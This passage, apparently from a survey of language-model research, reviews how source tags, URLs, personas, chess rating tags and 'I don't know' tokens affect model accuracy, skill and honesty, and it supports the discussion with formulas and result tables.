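The tagged model gained 0.5 points on average and the untagged model 0.1, so pretraining with addresses seems to make a model more responsive to them. But the two models differed little on the tests of factual knowledge. They gained about the same amount on TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA, and both got worse on ARC-Easy. Judging by the averages, most of the tagged model's extra gain came from three other tests, which cover physical common sense, social situations and working out what a pronoun refers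 to.

All these questions came with five solved examples. Without examples, the choice of address mattered more. Gao and colleagues compared two real sites, the trivia site Fact Monster and 4chan, an anonymous forum with a reputation for offensive posts:

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
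| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

### Format or accuracy?

Putting a trivia site's address in the prompt could make correct answers more likely, or it could make the model more likely to follow a question with a short answer. The second effect could also help, because web text can follow a question with other things, such as another question or a complaint about the first one.

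The solved examples also show the model the format, so their effect can be compared with that of the address. On CommonsenseQA, five examples raised the tagged model's score from 54.7% to 63.8%. The Fact Monster address alone raised it to 60.9%, about two thirds of that gain. On OpenBookQA, the address alone did slightly better than the examples alone. When the model already had the examples, adding an address raised its score by only 1.4 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.4 on OpenBookQA. These small gains are consistent with the address and the examples having mostly the same effect. That effect could still involve accuracy as well as format, because the answers in the examples are also correct.

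The 4chan result weakly supports the same conclusion. Putting the forum's address in the prompt lowered the model's CommonsenseQA score by 1.1 points, which could be chance in a test of about 1,000 questions. If the model used addresses mainly to judge who is right, its score would probably have dropped more. But 4chan is notorious for abuse rather than for mistakes about school science.

In pretraining, random strings worked as well as real domains, but the model had seen many pages under each string. It has seen no pages from an invented site such as factquizmaster.com, so it can't have learned how accurate the site is and can rely only on the words in its name. It may have learned that sites with "fact" in their names are usually right, or that sites with "quiz" in their names print questions and answers.

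A controlled experiment could test whether naming a source helps because of the source's accuracy or its format. Researchers would write two sets of quiz pages with the same layout and topics, make the answers 95% correct in one set and 60% correct in the other, and give each set a meaningless address during pretraining. They would then put each address in front of new questions. Since the two addresses signal the same format, only accuracy could explain a difference in the scores. A simpler check on existing models would compare factquizmaster.com with an invented site for joke quizzes. If the joke site helped nearly as much, format would explain most of the improvement. Either experiment should include an untagged model, which Gao and colleagues left out of their comparison of Fact Monster and 4chan.

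Addresses also affect toxicity. Gao and colleagues had both models write 4,096 short texts, prompted only with en.wikipedia.org, and scored them with Detoxify. The address lowered average toxicity in both models, and by more in the tagged model. The pages had no toxicity labels. The model only had to learn that Wikipedia pages rarely contain insults, which is a fact about their style and subject matter.

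### Turning up the strength of a tag

Fan and colleagues ran similar tests on their models trained with full web addresses, rounded quality scores, or labels for topic and format. Adding a suitable tag to the prompt raised the average score on nine tests by 0.5 points for addresses, 0.8 for topic and format, and 0.4 for the top quality score. Some of these gains only offset a drop from training with tags. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained with quality scores got 41.0% with no tag and 44.3% with "Quality Score: 5", but the model trained without tags got 45.1%.

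They then exaggerated the effect of the tags with classifier-free guidance, a technique borrowed from image generation. The model predicts each token twice, once with the tag and once without it, and the two predictions are combined:

p_guided(next) ∝ p(next | no tag) · [p(next | tag) / p(next | no tag)]^γ

The number γ sets the strength of the guidance. At 0 the tag has no effect, at 1 the formula gives ordinary conditional inference, and above 1 it amplifies whatever difference the tag makes. Guidance can therefore strengthen a preference for the truth only if the tag already produces one. Suppose a tag for medical articles doubles the odds of "neurological" against "tiring". At γ = 1.5, the setting Fan and colleagues mostly used, the odds rise by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. But if the tag leaves the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" unchanged, the factor is 1 at every γ, so guidance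 leaves them unchanged too.

Their models were too small to answer questions freely, so Fan and colleagues had them finish sentences about health and history. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated each continuation from 1 to 10. The table gives the average rating without a tag and then with guidance:

| Tag | Health, tagged model | Health, untagged model | History, tagged model | History, untagged model |
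|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 8.19 → 8.70 | 7.98 → 8.12 | 5.70 → 6.73 | 4.88 → 6.45 |
| Topic and format | 8.01 → 9.07 | 7.75 → 7.66 | 5.35 → 7.15 | 5.19 → 6.04 |
| Quality score of 5 | 8.20 → 8.69 | 8.37 → 8.09 | 5.36 → 6.45 | 5.52 → 7.04 |

Topic and format tags steered the model's output best, although they had not sped up training. Adding quality scores to the prompt improved the tagged model's ratings about as much as adding addresses did. On history, however, the same scores improved the untagged model's ratings even more, so the history results show no sign that training on the scores had helped.

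The ratings are noisy. The untagged model's baseline rating should be the same in every row, because the same model is completing the same sentences with no tag. But it ranges from 7.75 to 8.37 on health and from 4.88 to 5.52 on history, so a gain of half a point is weak evidence of a real improvement.

They also don't isolate accuracy, because GPT-4o gave a single score for coherence, correctness, plausibility and relevance. A fuller, more technical answer could earn a higher mark without being truer. Some of the printed samples are false. Given the address of the news site Medical Xpress, the model wrote that Paris is known for the discovery of insulin, HIV and X-rays. Only HIV was discovered there; insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg. Given a tag for a personal fashion blog, the model wrote at γ = 2 that Julius Caesar's assassins killed him for "his taste in makeup",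 and at γ = 4 that they killed him for wearing too much jewellery.

### "According to Wikipedia"

Most models have had no deliberate tags in pretraining, but they have read countless sentences that begin "According to". Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, asked whether such phrases could make a model draw on a trusted source. They measured how much of a model's output appears word for word in Wikipedia:

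QUIP = (25-character sequences in the output that occur in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character sequences in the output)

Wikipedia's own pages score 99.9%, and random documents from a large mixed corpus score about 17%. The researchers had ChatGPT answer trivia questions and explain each answer, and they calculated the score from the explanation. Natural Questions and TriviaQA are two standard question sets:

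| Added after the question | Overlap with Wikipedia, Natural Questions | Correct, Natural Questions | Correct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| An instruction to answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| An instruction to use only what Wikipedia supports | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| A statement that a direct quote from Wikipedia follows | 33.8% | 27.6% | 70.1% |
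| A statement by an "expert editor for Wikipedia" | 33.0% | 30.2% | 73.2% |
| An instruction to use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |

The named source clearly affected the wording of the answers. Overlap with Wikipedia was more than ten points higher when the prompt restricted the model to Wikipedia than when it asked for Reddit, but accuracy differed by only 2.3 points on one question set and 0.8 on the other. Promising a direct quote raised the overlap a little and made the answers much worse.

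Other models and subjects gave somewhat better results. The older text-davinci-003 answered about a fifth more of the Natural Questions correctly with the Wikipedia-only instruction than without it. Asking ChatGPT to rely on the US tax code raised its accuracy on tax cases from 52% to 55%, and naming PubMed, a database of medical research, added about a point on two medical tests.

Weller and colleagues also checked 200 outputs by hand and found fabrications in 6% of those with the most overlap and 20% of those with the least. This doesn't show that quoting prevents errors, because overlap was also higher for questions about well-known people and things, which a model is more likely to get right anyway. When asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about forest fires, one model answered "Only you can remember", and the Wikipedia instruction made its explanation for that wrong answer better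 sourced.

### Asking the model to be an expert

The "expert editor" in the last table is a persona prompt, which tells the model who it is supposed to be. The study that popularised expert personas reported that they drastically improved answers, based on ratings of overall quality. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports a retest that measured accuracy on reasoning problems instead. The average gain was 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = .21).

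More recent results are worse for the method. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave models personas of different lengths. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician persona.

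The personas did improve some other results. On open-ended requests, which a language model graded out of 10, they raised the scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science by 0.60, but lowered the scores for coding by 0.65 and for the humanities by 0.20. Hu and colleagues think the science persona added no knowledge and only led the model to lay out its answers in a way that the grader scored higher. With a "safety monitor" persona, a model refused 70.9% of harmful requests in one test, up from 53.2%.

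They suggest that a persona makes a model focus on following instructions and recall facts less well. They didn't test this directly, and the results don't fit neatly into a split between format and knowledge. Good answers about science and history depend equally on facts, yet answers improved in one subject and got worse in the other.

A comparison with mismatched personas is more informative. In two models trained on worked-out reasoning, nearly every persona improved the reasoning, coding and science scores, regardless of its claimed field. The added text seems to have prompted the models to reason at greater length, so the claimed expertise was largely irrelevant. In ordinary instruction-following models, however, an expert persona that matched the task generally did better than a random one.

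### When sources in the prompt disagree

A prompt can also name sources for claims that it contains, as happens when a model answers from search results. Schuster and colleagues tested how 13 open models choose between such claims. They showed each model two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They also invented the sources, so that no real newspaper's reputation could affect the result. To measure the influence of a source, they compared the probability of answer A with and without the sources named:

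preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If a model gives A a probability of 50% when the tables have no sources, and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference is 15 percentage points. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders because models often favour a table based on its position.

Eleven of the 13 models ranked government and newspapers above individuals and social media users, and government ranked first overall. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, and preferred a claim with any named source to one without.

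Repetition could overturn this ranking. The researchers set a government table against a social media claim and varied how the claim appeared:

| Social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, with a table each | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 points |

The models responded strongly when the text appeared twice, even from the same user, and hardly at all when a second user supported it without repeating it, although only the second user's support should have added weight. Telling them to consider the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with further training, in which the small model Gemma-3-4B learned to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice.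 Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training removed 79.2% of the repetition effect in one comparison and kept 72.5% of the original preference.

Because both details in each pair were invented and equally plausible, the study measures the models' preferences, not their accuracy. Preferring a government registry for a date of birth may well be sensible. The models also chose too readily. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%, even though the prompt gave little basis for choosing.

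Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested models on real facts they already knew, keeping only questions that a model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then added misleading text to the prompt. Some of it directly contradicted the right answer, and some made true statements about a different but similar person or thing. The text's apparent source ranged from friends and blogs to academic papers and well-known news outlets. Models answered less accurately when the misleading text appeared to come from a more authoritative source.

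The drop was larger for facts where the model often failed related questions. On these less secure facts, about a third of the total, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 75.2% under misleading sources. Asking it to reason step by step before answering lowered accuracy further, to 59.3%, while asking it to reconsider after answering raised accuracy to 84.1%.

### Sound statistics and impossible ones

A claim can also look trustworthy because of how its author presents it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and asked for a single figure. They measured how far one source, an analyst, moved the model's estimate with a source preference index:

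SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the others' figures. An index of 0 means that the estimate equals the others' average, and 1 means that it equals the analyst's figure. In one conversation, the others put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52% to 55%, an index of 0.82 to 0.91.

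The analyst's statistics in that conversation were impossible. The stated margin of error ran from 48.97% to 49.03%, but with the 2,400 customers in the study design, it should have been more than fifty times as wide. Sonnet flagged the range as suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the analyst significant weight.

Across models and scenarios, an analyst with no supporting method had little influence when everyone else disagreed. A suitable method gave the analyst a lot of influence, and valid statistics added more. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones, while technical jargon from an unrelated field added almost nothing. The models distinguished methods that suited the question from those that didn't, but often failed to check the numbers.

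The 74% combines three scenarios that differ in an important way. The table gives the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where 25% would be an equal share, for the two larger Claude models:

| Scenario and model | Identified the error when reviewing the claim alone | Influence with method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
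| Customer retention, Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Advertising, Opus 4.5 | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Advertising, Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Disease rates, Opus 4.5 | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease rates, Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |

In the advertising scenario, the models could rarely find the error even when they looked for it, so they trusted the analyst more because they couldn't recognize the error than because they didn't check. In the retention scenario, the analyst had no more influence when giving impossible statistics than when giving none, though a strict reader might have stopped trusting the analyst altogether. The disease scenario is the best evidence for Pradhan and Goley's argument that models can detect bad evidence but don't do so when weighing sources. There the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97, which was higher than the measurements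 could support. Both models nearly always identified the problem when they reviewed the claim by itself, yet in the conversation they gave the analyst more influence than when the figure was valid.

Asking the models to think critically about all the sources made no real difference. Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for, and concluded that such instructions made models sceptical of good and bad evidence alike. Their checklist results are more encouraging. In Opus 4.5, the analyst's index fell from 0.67 to 0.28 with impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 with valid ones, and the gap between the two widened in all six models. But writing the checklist required already knowing what was wrong with the statistics.

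## Can a tag carry skill or accuracy apart from manner?

A tag can carry skill, at least in chess. Models trained on games tagged with the players' ratings play far better when a user requests a high rating than a low one, although they fall short of the requested rating near the top of the scale. Chess suits the question because we can judge a move by the game's result or with an engine, a program that plays better than any person, rather than by how the move looks.

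### Requesting a rating

A chess player's rating, usually called Elo, goes up with wins and down with losses. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. Because a rating sums up many games, it largely avoids the problem that a tag on a single success may reflect luck.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a 355-million-parameter model called Allie on 91 million games from the website Lichess. Each game began with a tag for each player's rating. The model learned one vector (a list of numbers that the network reads in place of a word) for a weak player rated 500 and another for a strong player rated 3000. For a player rated k, it blended the two:

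e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 1500 is therefore 60% weak and 40% strong, and the model can learn about a rare rating from games at nearby ratings.

The researchers had Allie play people online, with its tag set to the opponent's rating. In some versions Allie also searched, which means that it tried out possible continuations before choosing a move. The table gives the rating that corresponds to its results:

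| Version of Allie | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1134 | 2136 |
| The same amount of search for every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| More search where people would think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

When the chess model Allie played without search, raising the requested rating by 1,400 points made it about 1,000 points stronger. Imitating only the style of a strong player would not have produced this gain, because the opponents were trying to win.

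*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) studied single moves instead of whole games. Its model predicts what a person with a given rating would play, including that person's mistakes. In about 22% of test positions, the model chose an inferior move at low ratings and the best move at every rating above some threshold. The probability of the best move rose steadily with the rating in 27% of positions, compared with only 1% for an earlier system that had a separate model for each rating level. Most moves don't depend on the tag, since even a large change in the player's own rating altered at most 22% of Maia-2's choices.

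### Knowledge that a low rating leaves unused

A low rating might remove knowledge from the model's internal state, or it might only change how the model uses that knowledge. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating but played the best move at higher ratings. They trained linear probes to detect 172 features of a position, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's activations. The probes' accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating.

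The team then tried to recover good moves at low ratings. One method amplified the internal features associated with a threat or other concept. Another retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a move, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The table shows how often each version chose the best move:

| Requested rating | Original model | Amplified features | New final layer |
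|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The researchers selected positions where the rating makes a difference, so the original model's steep rise doesn't represent its play in general. The result with the new final layer is more informative. That layer could only reweight what the network had already worked out, so the network had most of the information needed for the best move even at the lowest rating.

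The new layer had seen correct moves in training, so it might simply have learned to play better chess. To check this, the researchers trained a separate layer for each concept and tested it on positions involving other concepts, where it mostly did worse than the original. They also trained layers only on the model's states at the highest rating, and these still found the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest rating.

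The tag therefore seems mainly to select how the model uses its knowledge, much as an agent's token selected between ready-made answers in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. But the 172 features all describe the current board. Tang and colleagues found that probes recovered an engine's overall evaluation of a position better at higher ratings, so a low rating may still weaken how well the model represents who is winning.

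### Where the rating tag stops working

Without search, Allie roughly matched opponents rated below 2100 but scored only 11.1% against those above 2400. Zhang and colleagues had balanced the training data so that each 100-point rating band supplied about the same number of games, so a shortage of games by strong players does not obviously explain the weakness. Adding search closed the gap. The search used Allie's own predictions of good moves and likely winners, learned from the same human games, so the improvement came from extra computation. Strong players calculate ahead, and the model had learned to predict many of their moves but could not do all of that calculation in one step.

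Later models have the same difficulty. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) requested a rating of 2800 from Allie 2.0 and Maia-3 and had them play without search against the chess engine Stockfish, set to 2000. Allie 2.0 performed at 2232 and Maia-3 at 2271. Stockfish's rating scale differs from Lichess's, so the exact shortfall is uncertain.

In the same test, networks trained on an engine's evaluations of moves performed at 2403 to 2584, also without search. So a network can play better in one step than these models do, and the limit depends partly on what a network can learn from human games.

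None of these results shows a tag producing stronger play than that of the best players in the training data. Maia-2 puts every rating above 2000 in one band, so a user can't request grandmaster-level play. Allie's formula would accept a rating of 3500 (γ = −0.2), but Allie played only opponents rated from 1000 to 2600.

A model can surpass its training data by another route. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, without telling the models any ratings. If a model perfectly imitates an equal mixture of k players, its average score R is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them:

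R(mixture) = (1/k) · [R(player 1) + … + R(player k)] ≤ R(best player)

The result changes if the model always plays its most probable move. Suppose three players each find the best move 40% of the time, and each has a different mistake they make the rest of the time. In the mixture of their moves, the best move has a 40% probability and each mistake has 20%. A model that samples from this mixture is right 40% of the time, while one that takes the most probable move is right every time.

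When the models chose moves almost this way, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, probably because stronger players' moves vary less and leave fewer individual errors to cancel out. The experiment used no tags, and this way of choosing moves would not remove a mistake that most players share.

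The paper also mentions Decision Transformer, a reinforcement-learning model that outperformed its training examples when researchers requested a higher score than any example had achieved. A tag can therefore sometimes elicit better performance than the training data contains, but nobody has shown this with chess ratings.

### Requests that the labels never covered

Badanin's own model, CHSM8, takes a written description instead of a rating. Language models described how one side had played in each of about 30 million games, and CHSM8 learned to predict that side's moves from these descriptions.

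The model follows requests about manner well. When asked to castle queenside and storm the enemy king with pawns, it castled queenside in 89% of games, up from 13%. Requests about strength had no measurable effect. The model performed at a rating of 1794 without a description, and at about the same level when told to play like an 800-rated player or to play badly on purpose. Every player described in training was rated at least 2200, so no description accompanied weak play. The model's play got clearly worse only when the request named specific bad habits, such as ignoring every threat, which lowered its performance to 1605.

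When told to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material, CHSM8 lost about 40 points of strength. Given the same request after further training to follow descriptions more closely, it lost about 150. Yet the people in the training data had won 53.8% of the games in which they sacrificed. The model had learned to sacrifice in the manner of good players, but apparently not to tell which sacrifices would work. The comparison is imperfect because those people were playing other people, while the model was playing an engine.

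### What a poor labeller teaches

Two language models, Gemma-4-31B and Apertus-v1.5-70B, wrote the original descriptions. Each received the moves and a list of facts measured from the board, such as whether the queens were still on it. Badanin checked the descriptions against these facts and found that 4.6% of Gemma's and 16.5% of Apertus's contradicted them, most often by describing a sacrifice that hadn't happened.

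Labelling every game with Gemma would have been too slow, so Badanin trained a small language model to write the remaining descriptions. This model picked up its teachers' bad habits:

| Descriptions used to train the small labeller | Share of its own descriptions that contradicted the board |
|---|---|
| Gemma and Apertus | 14–19% |
| Gemma only | 4.5% |
| Gemma only, without the sets that contained a contradiction | 0.5% |

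CHSM8 might also have learned a labeller's phrasing instead of the chess it described. To test this, Badanin trained versions of the model on one labeller's descriptions and tested them on another's. Badanin measured how much better they predicted a game's moves when given that game's description than when given one from a different game.

With Gemma's descriptions in both training and testing, the advantage was 0.061 nats per move. It was 0.068 when the small labeller wrote the test descriptions, so what the model had learned carried over to another labeller's descriptions. But that labeller had learned from Gemma and may share its phrasing. When Apertus wrote either set, the advantage was only 0.013 to 0.017. The model trained on Gemma's descriptions gained about as much from Apertus's descriptions as the model trained on them did, which suggests that unfamiliar phrasing did not cause the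 smaller advantage.

The problem was that Apertus described nearly every game as a king attack with pawn pushes, trades and sacrifices. Keeping only the Apertus descriptions that passed the check didn't help the small labeller either, since a description can be consistent with the facts and still be too general to teach a model anything.

### Faithfulness and popularity

An older experiment on text came closer to tagging for accuracy. In *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), Katja Filippova used a dataset that pairs tables of facts about people with the opening sentences of their Wikipedia biographies. Many of those sentences contain details not in the table, so a model trained on them learns to invent details. Filippova scored each sentence by how much it added to its table, turned the score into a tag, and requested the tag for the least added information when generating text. The method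 improved faithfulness to the table in both automatic tests and human ratings.

Faithfulness to a table is easier for a model to act on than truth in general, because the facts are in its input and it doesn't have to recall them. Part of the gain could come from shorter sentences that claim less. A faithful model can also be wrong, since it repeats any error in the table.

Running a model's code can show whether it works. Some of the files used to train StarCoder, an open model released by the BigCode project in 2023, carried a tag for their repository's number of GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. BigCode does not appear to have published a test of how changing only that tag affects correctness. An earlier BigCode model, SantaCoder, gives some reason to expect little effect, since its code got worse when it was trained only on files from repositories with at least five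 stars. Stars measure popularity, which depends on what a project is for as well as how well it works.

### Naming the dataset behind an answer

In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual order by training models to write a provenance tag after their answers. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, including medical questions, common misconceptions and facts about invented authors. A special token at the start of the prompt switched the tags on.

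The models named the right dataset for about 96% of new questions. A small classifier that saw only the answers did slightly better, at about 98%, so an answer's wording and content usually reveal its dataset. To remove these clues, another test used two-option versions of the medical and misconception questions and required a single-letter reply. The models still named the right dataset at a high rate, but the accuracy of methods that relied on the answer alone fell sharply.

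This is evidence against reliance on format, because the only multiple-choice dataset in training was about hazardous weapons and hacking knowledge, and a model relying on format would have named that one. But the models had access to the question, unlike the other methods, and a question about symptoms points to the medical dataset whatever the answer looks like. The same objection applies to another test, in which the models scored 100% on newly written questions about the invented authors. An author's name is enough to identify the dataset, because no other dataset mentions that person.

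So the models may have learned to recognise topics without any record of where they learned a fact. A stricter test would randomly divide similar facts about similar invented people between two datasets, so that topic gave no clue to the source. The test questions would not mention the dataset and would be about people whose facts the models had seen without a tag. The alias experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues came close to this design, and probes found no trace of the source when the model answered a question about a definition in the standard word order.

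### When a tag carries more than manner

These cases suggest that a tag can carry skill or accuracy if the property varies within the training data, the labels track it well, and the model can do the computation that the property requires. The table applies these conditions to each case:

| Case | Does the property vary in the data? | Do the labels track it? | Can the model compute it? | Result |
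|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings up to about 2100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strength follows the tag |
| Chess ratings near 2500, without search | Yes | Yes | Only partly | Strength falls short |
| Weak play in CHSM8 | No | No | Yes | No effect |
| Playing style, as described by Apertus | Yes | Poorly | Yes | Weak effect |
| Faithfulness to a table of facts | Yes | Roughly | Yes | More faithful text |
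| Correct code, tagged by GitHub stars | Yes | Poorly | Partly | No known gain |
| Source dataset in DebugLM | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Right tag, perhaps from the topic |

The condition about computation could be circular, because often the only sign that a task was beyond the model is that the model failed at it. Allie is independent evidence for the condition, since its developers changed only the amount of computation and the missing strength appeared.

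Even together, the conditions may not be enough. DebugLM's labels were perfectly accurate, but topic predicted them just as well, so training didn't require the model to retain information about its sources. Chess leaves less room for such a shortcut because a game record consists of moves, and a model can't keep predicting a strong player's moves without choosing many good ones. In prose, a model can match an expert's vocabulary and tone for pages while getting the facts wrong.

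## Can tags steer a model toward honesty?

A tag that names a good source may make a model's answers more accurate, but it can't by itself make the model honest, because honesty depends on what the model knows and the tag describes whoever wrote the document. Tokens for "I don't know" have worked better because researchers base them on the model's own mistakes.

### A reliable source and an honest speaker

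An encyclopaedia is reliable partly because its editors leave out what they can't establish. They seldom write "I don't know", and when they list a date as unknown, they usually mean that no historian has found it. An editor who simply doesn't know the date looks it up or leaves it out. So when a user asks about something the model never learned, the continuation most like an encyclopaedia is an invented entry.

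Take two imaginary village chapels, at Aldby and Norby. The model has memorised when builders finished the chapel at Aldby, but has no idea about Norby. Suppose that pages with an encyclopaedia tag give a date 99% of the time. Suppose also that a second tag marks a forum whose writers answer "I don't know" to 70% of such questions. A model that copies these rates behaves as follows:

| Tag in the prompt | Aldby (the model knows) | Norby (the model doesn't know) |
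|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | Right date 99%, "unknown" 1% | Invented date 99%, "unknown" 1% |
| Forum that admits ignorance | Right date 30%, "I don't know" 70% | Invented date 30%, "I don't know" 70% |

The forum tag prevents most of the inventions about Norby, but it also makes the model deny knowing about Aldby, which is dishonest too. If the model can answer a share k of the questions, and admits ignorance at a rate r whatever it knows, its share of honest replies is

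k · (1 − r) + (1 − k) · r

When k is one half, the result is one half for every r, so the tag determines only which kind of dishonesty the user gets.

A real forum would do better than this, because people and language models both struggle with obscure questions. If the writers admit ignorance on 90% of obscure questions and 20% of famous ones, and the model knows only the famous answers, its honest share rises to 85%. But the model's knowledge won't always match the writers'. Anyone in Norby can read the date over the chapel door, even if the model doesn't know it, and a large model has memorised many facts that nobody on a forum would know.

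### Tokens based on the model's own errors

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, avoided this mismatch by letting the model's predictions decide where the admissions go. They added an "I don't know" token, or IDK token, to existing models and continued pretraining on ordinary text. Normally the training target puts all its weight on the word that really came next. Whenever the model's favourite word was wrong, the researchers moved a share λ of that weight to the IDK token:

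λ = ½ · (1 − p(right word) / p(favourite word))

If a model predicts that "Paris is the capital of" continues with "Germany" at 60% and "France" at 15%, λ is 0.375, so the target becomes 62.5% "France" and 37.5% IDK. If "France" is already the most likely prediction, λ is zero and an extra penalty discourages the IDK token. The text needs no labels, and the same sentence can make IDK more likely in one model and less likely in another, depending on what each model already predicts.

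The table shows results for Mistral-7B after a billion tokens of this training. The shares of wrong and withheld answers follow from the published precision and recall:

| Method | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Withheld | PopQA: right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0% | 35.5% | 64.5% | 0% |
| Several sampled answers must agree | 52.5% | 24.1% | 23.4% | 20.4% | 9.3% | 70.3% |
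| IDK token | 52.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% | 20.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% |

On TriviaQA, the model gave fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. On PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, it also gave fewer wrong answers, but its right answers fell by 15 points. The method in the middle row needs no new token and achieved most of the same improvement. The original model's behaviour therefore already contained much of the information about which questions it couldn't answer correctly, and training on the token turned this into an explicit signal.

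The signal marks words that the model can't predict, which isn't quite the same as marking facts it hasn't learned. In long passages, the IDK token was likely to come up so often that Cohen and colleagues ignored it when they tested summaries. The "right word" is also whatever comes next in the training text, so a model that confidently predicts a popular misconception isn't trained towards the token when the text contains that misconception.

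Training was also fragile in small models. In the two smallest, the token's starting probability was so low that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the penalty enormous. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model predicted no words correctly.

Some evidence suggests that the training affects more than the output. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports that after this training, whether a model's answer will be correct can be predicted more accurately from its early layers.

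A newer method tags whole answers. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), researchers from Naver Cloud and two Korean universities sampled five answers to each training question. If all five were wrong, they put an IDK token after the reference answer. The trained model still answers, then adds the token to signal that the answer may be wrong. When asked where the host of a television programme was born, it gave the wrong answer, "Glasgow, Scotland", and added the token.

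On a set of general questions, the model flagged 11.4% of its right answers, compared with 50.2% for an older method that sorts questions into known and unknown. Of the answers it flagged, 92.1% were wrong, but random flagging would have scored about 70%, because that share of all its answers was wrong. The published rates imply that the model flagged about 56% of its wrong answers on general questions and only about 22% on a set of science questions.

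### Paying a model to report its doubts

Rewards can link the signal to the model's knowledge more directly. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state its confidence p after each answer. A right answer earned 2p − p² and a wrong one −p². If the model's real chance of being right is q, its expected reward is

q · (2p − p²) − (1 − q) · p² = 2qp − p²

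The model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. Before training, its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 points on average. Afterwards the gap was 4.5 points, and accuracy had risen from 34.5% to 35.8%. Guo and colleagues examined the model's internal activity and concluded that training had sharpened a confidence signal that was already there.

They trained another version to write the word "uncertain" as a marker during its reasoning. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. If q is the model's chance of being right, using the marker raises the expected score when 3.5q > 7q − 2, or when q is below about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%.

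Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain could come from the model finishing more of its answers. The share of responses that reached a final answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

A developer can also state the penalty for a mistake in the prompt. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), some training prompts include a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and "I don't know" scores zero. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the IDK formula.) Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ), or 75% when λ is 3. A line like this could serve as a tag for caution, and its meaning would come from the scoring rather than from the habits of any group of writers.

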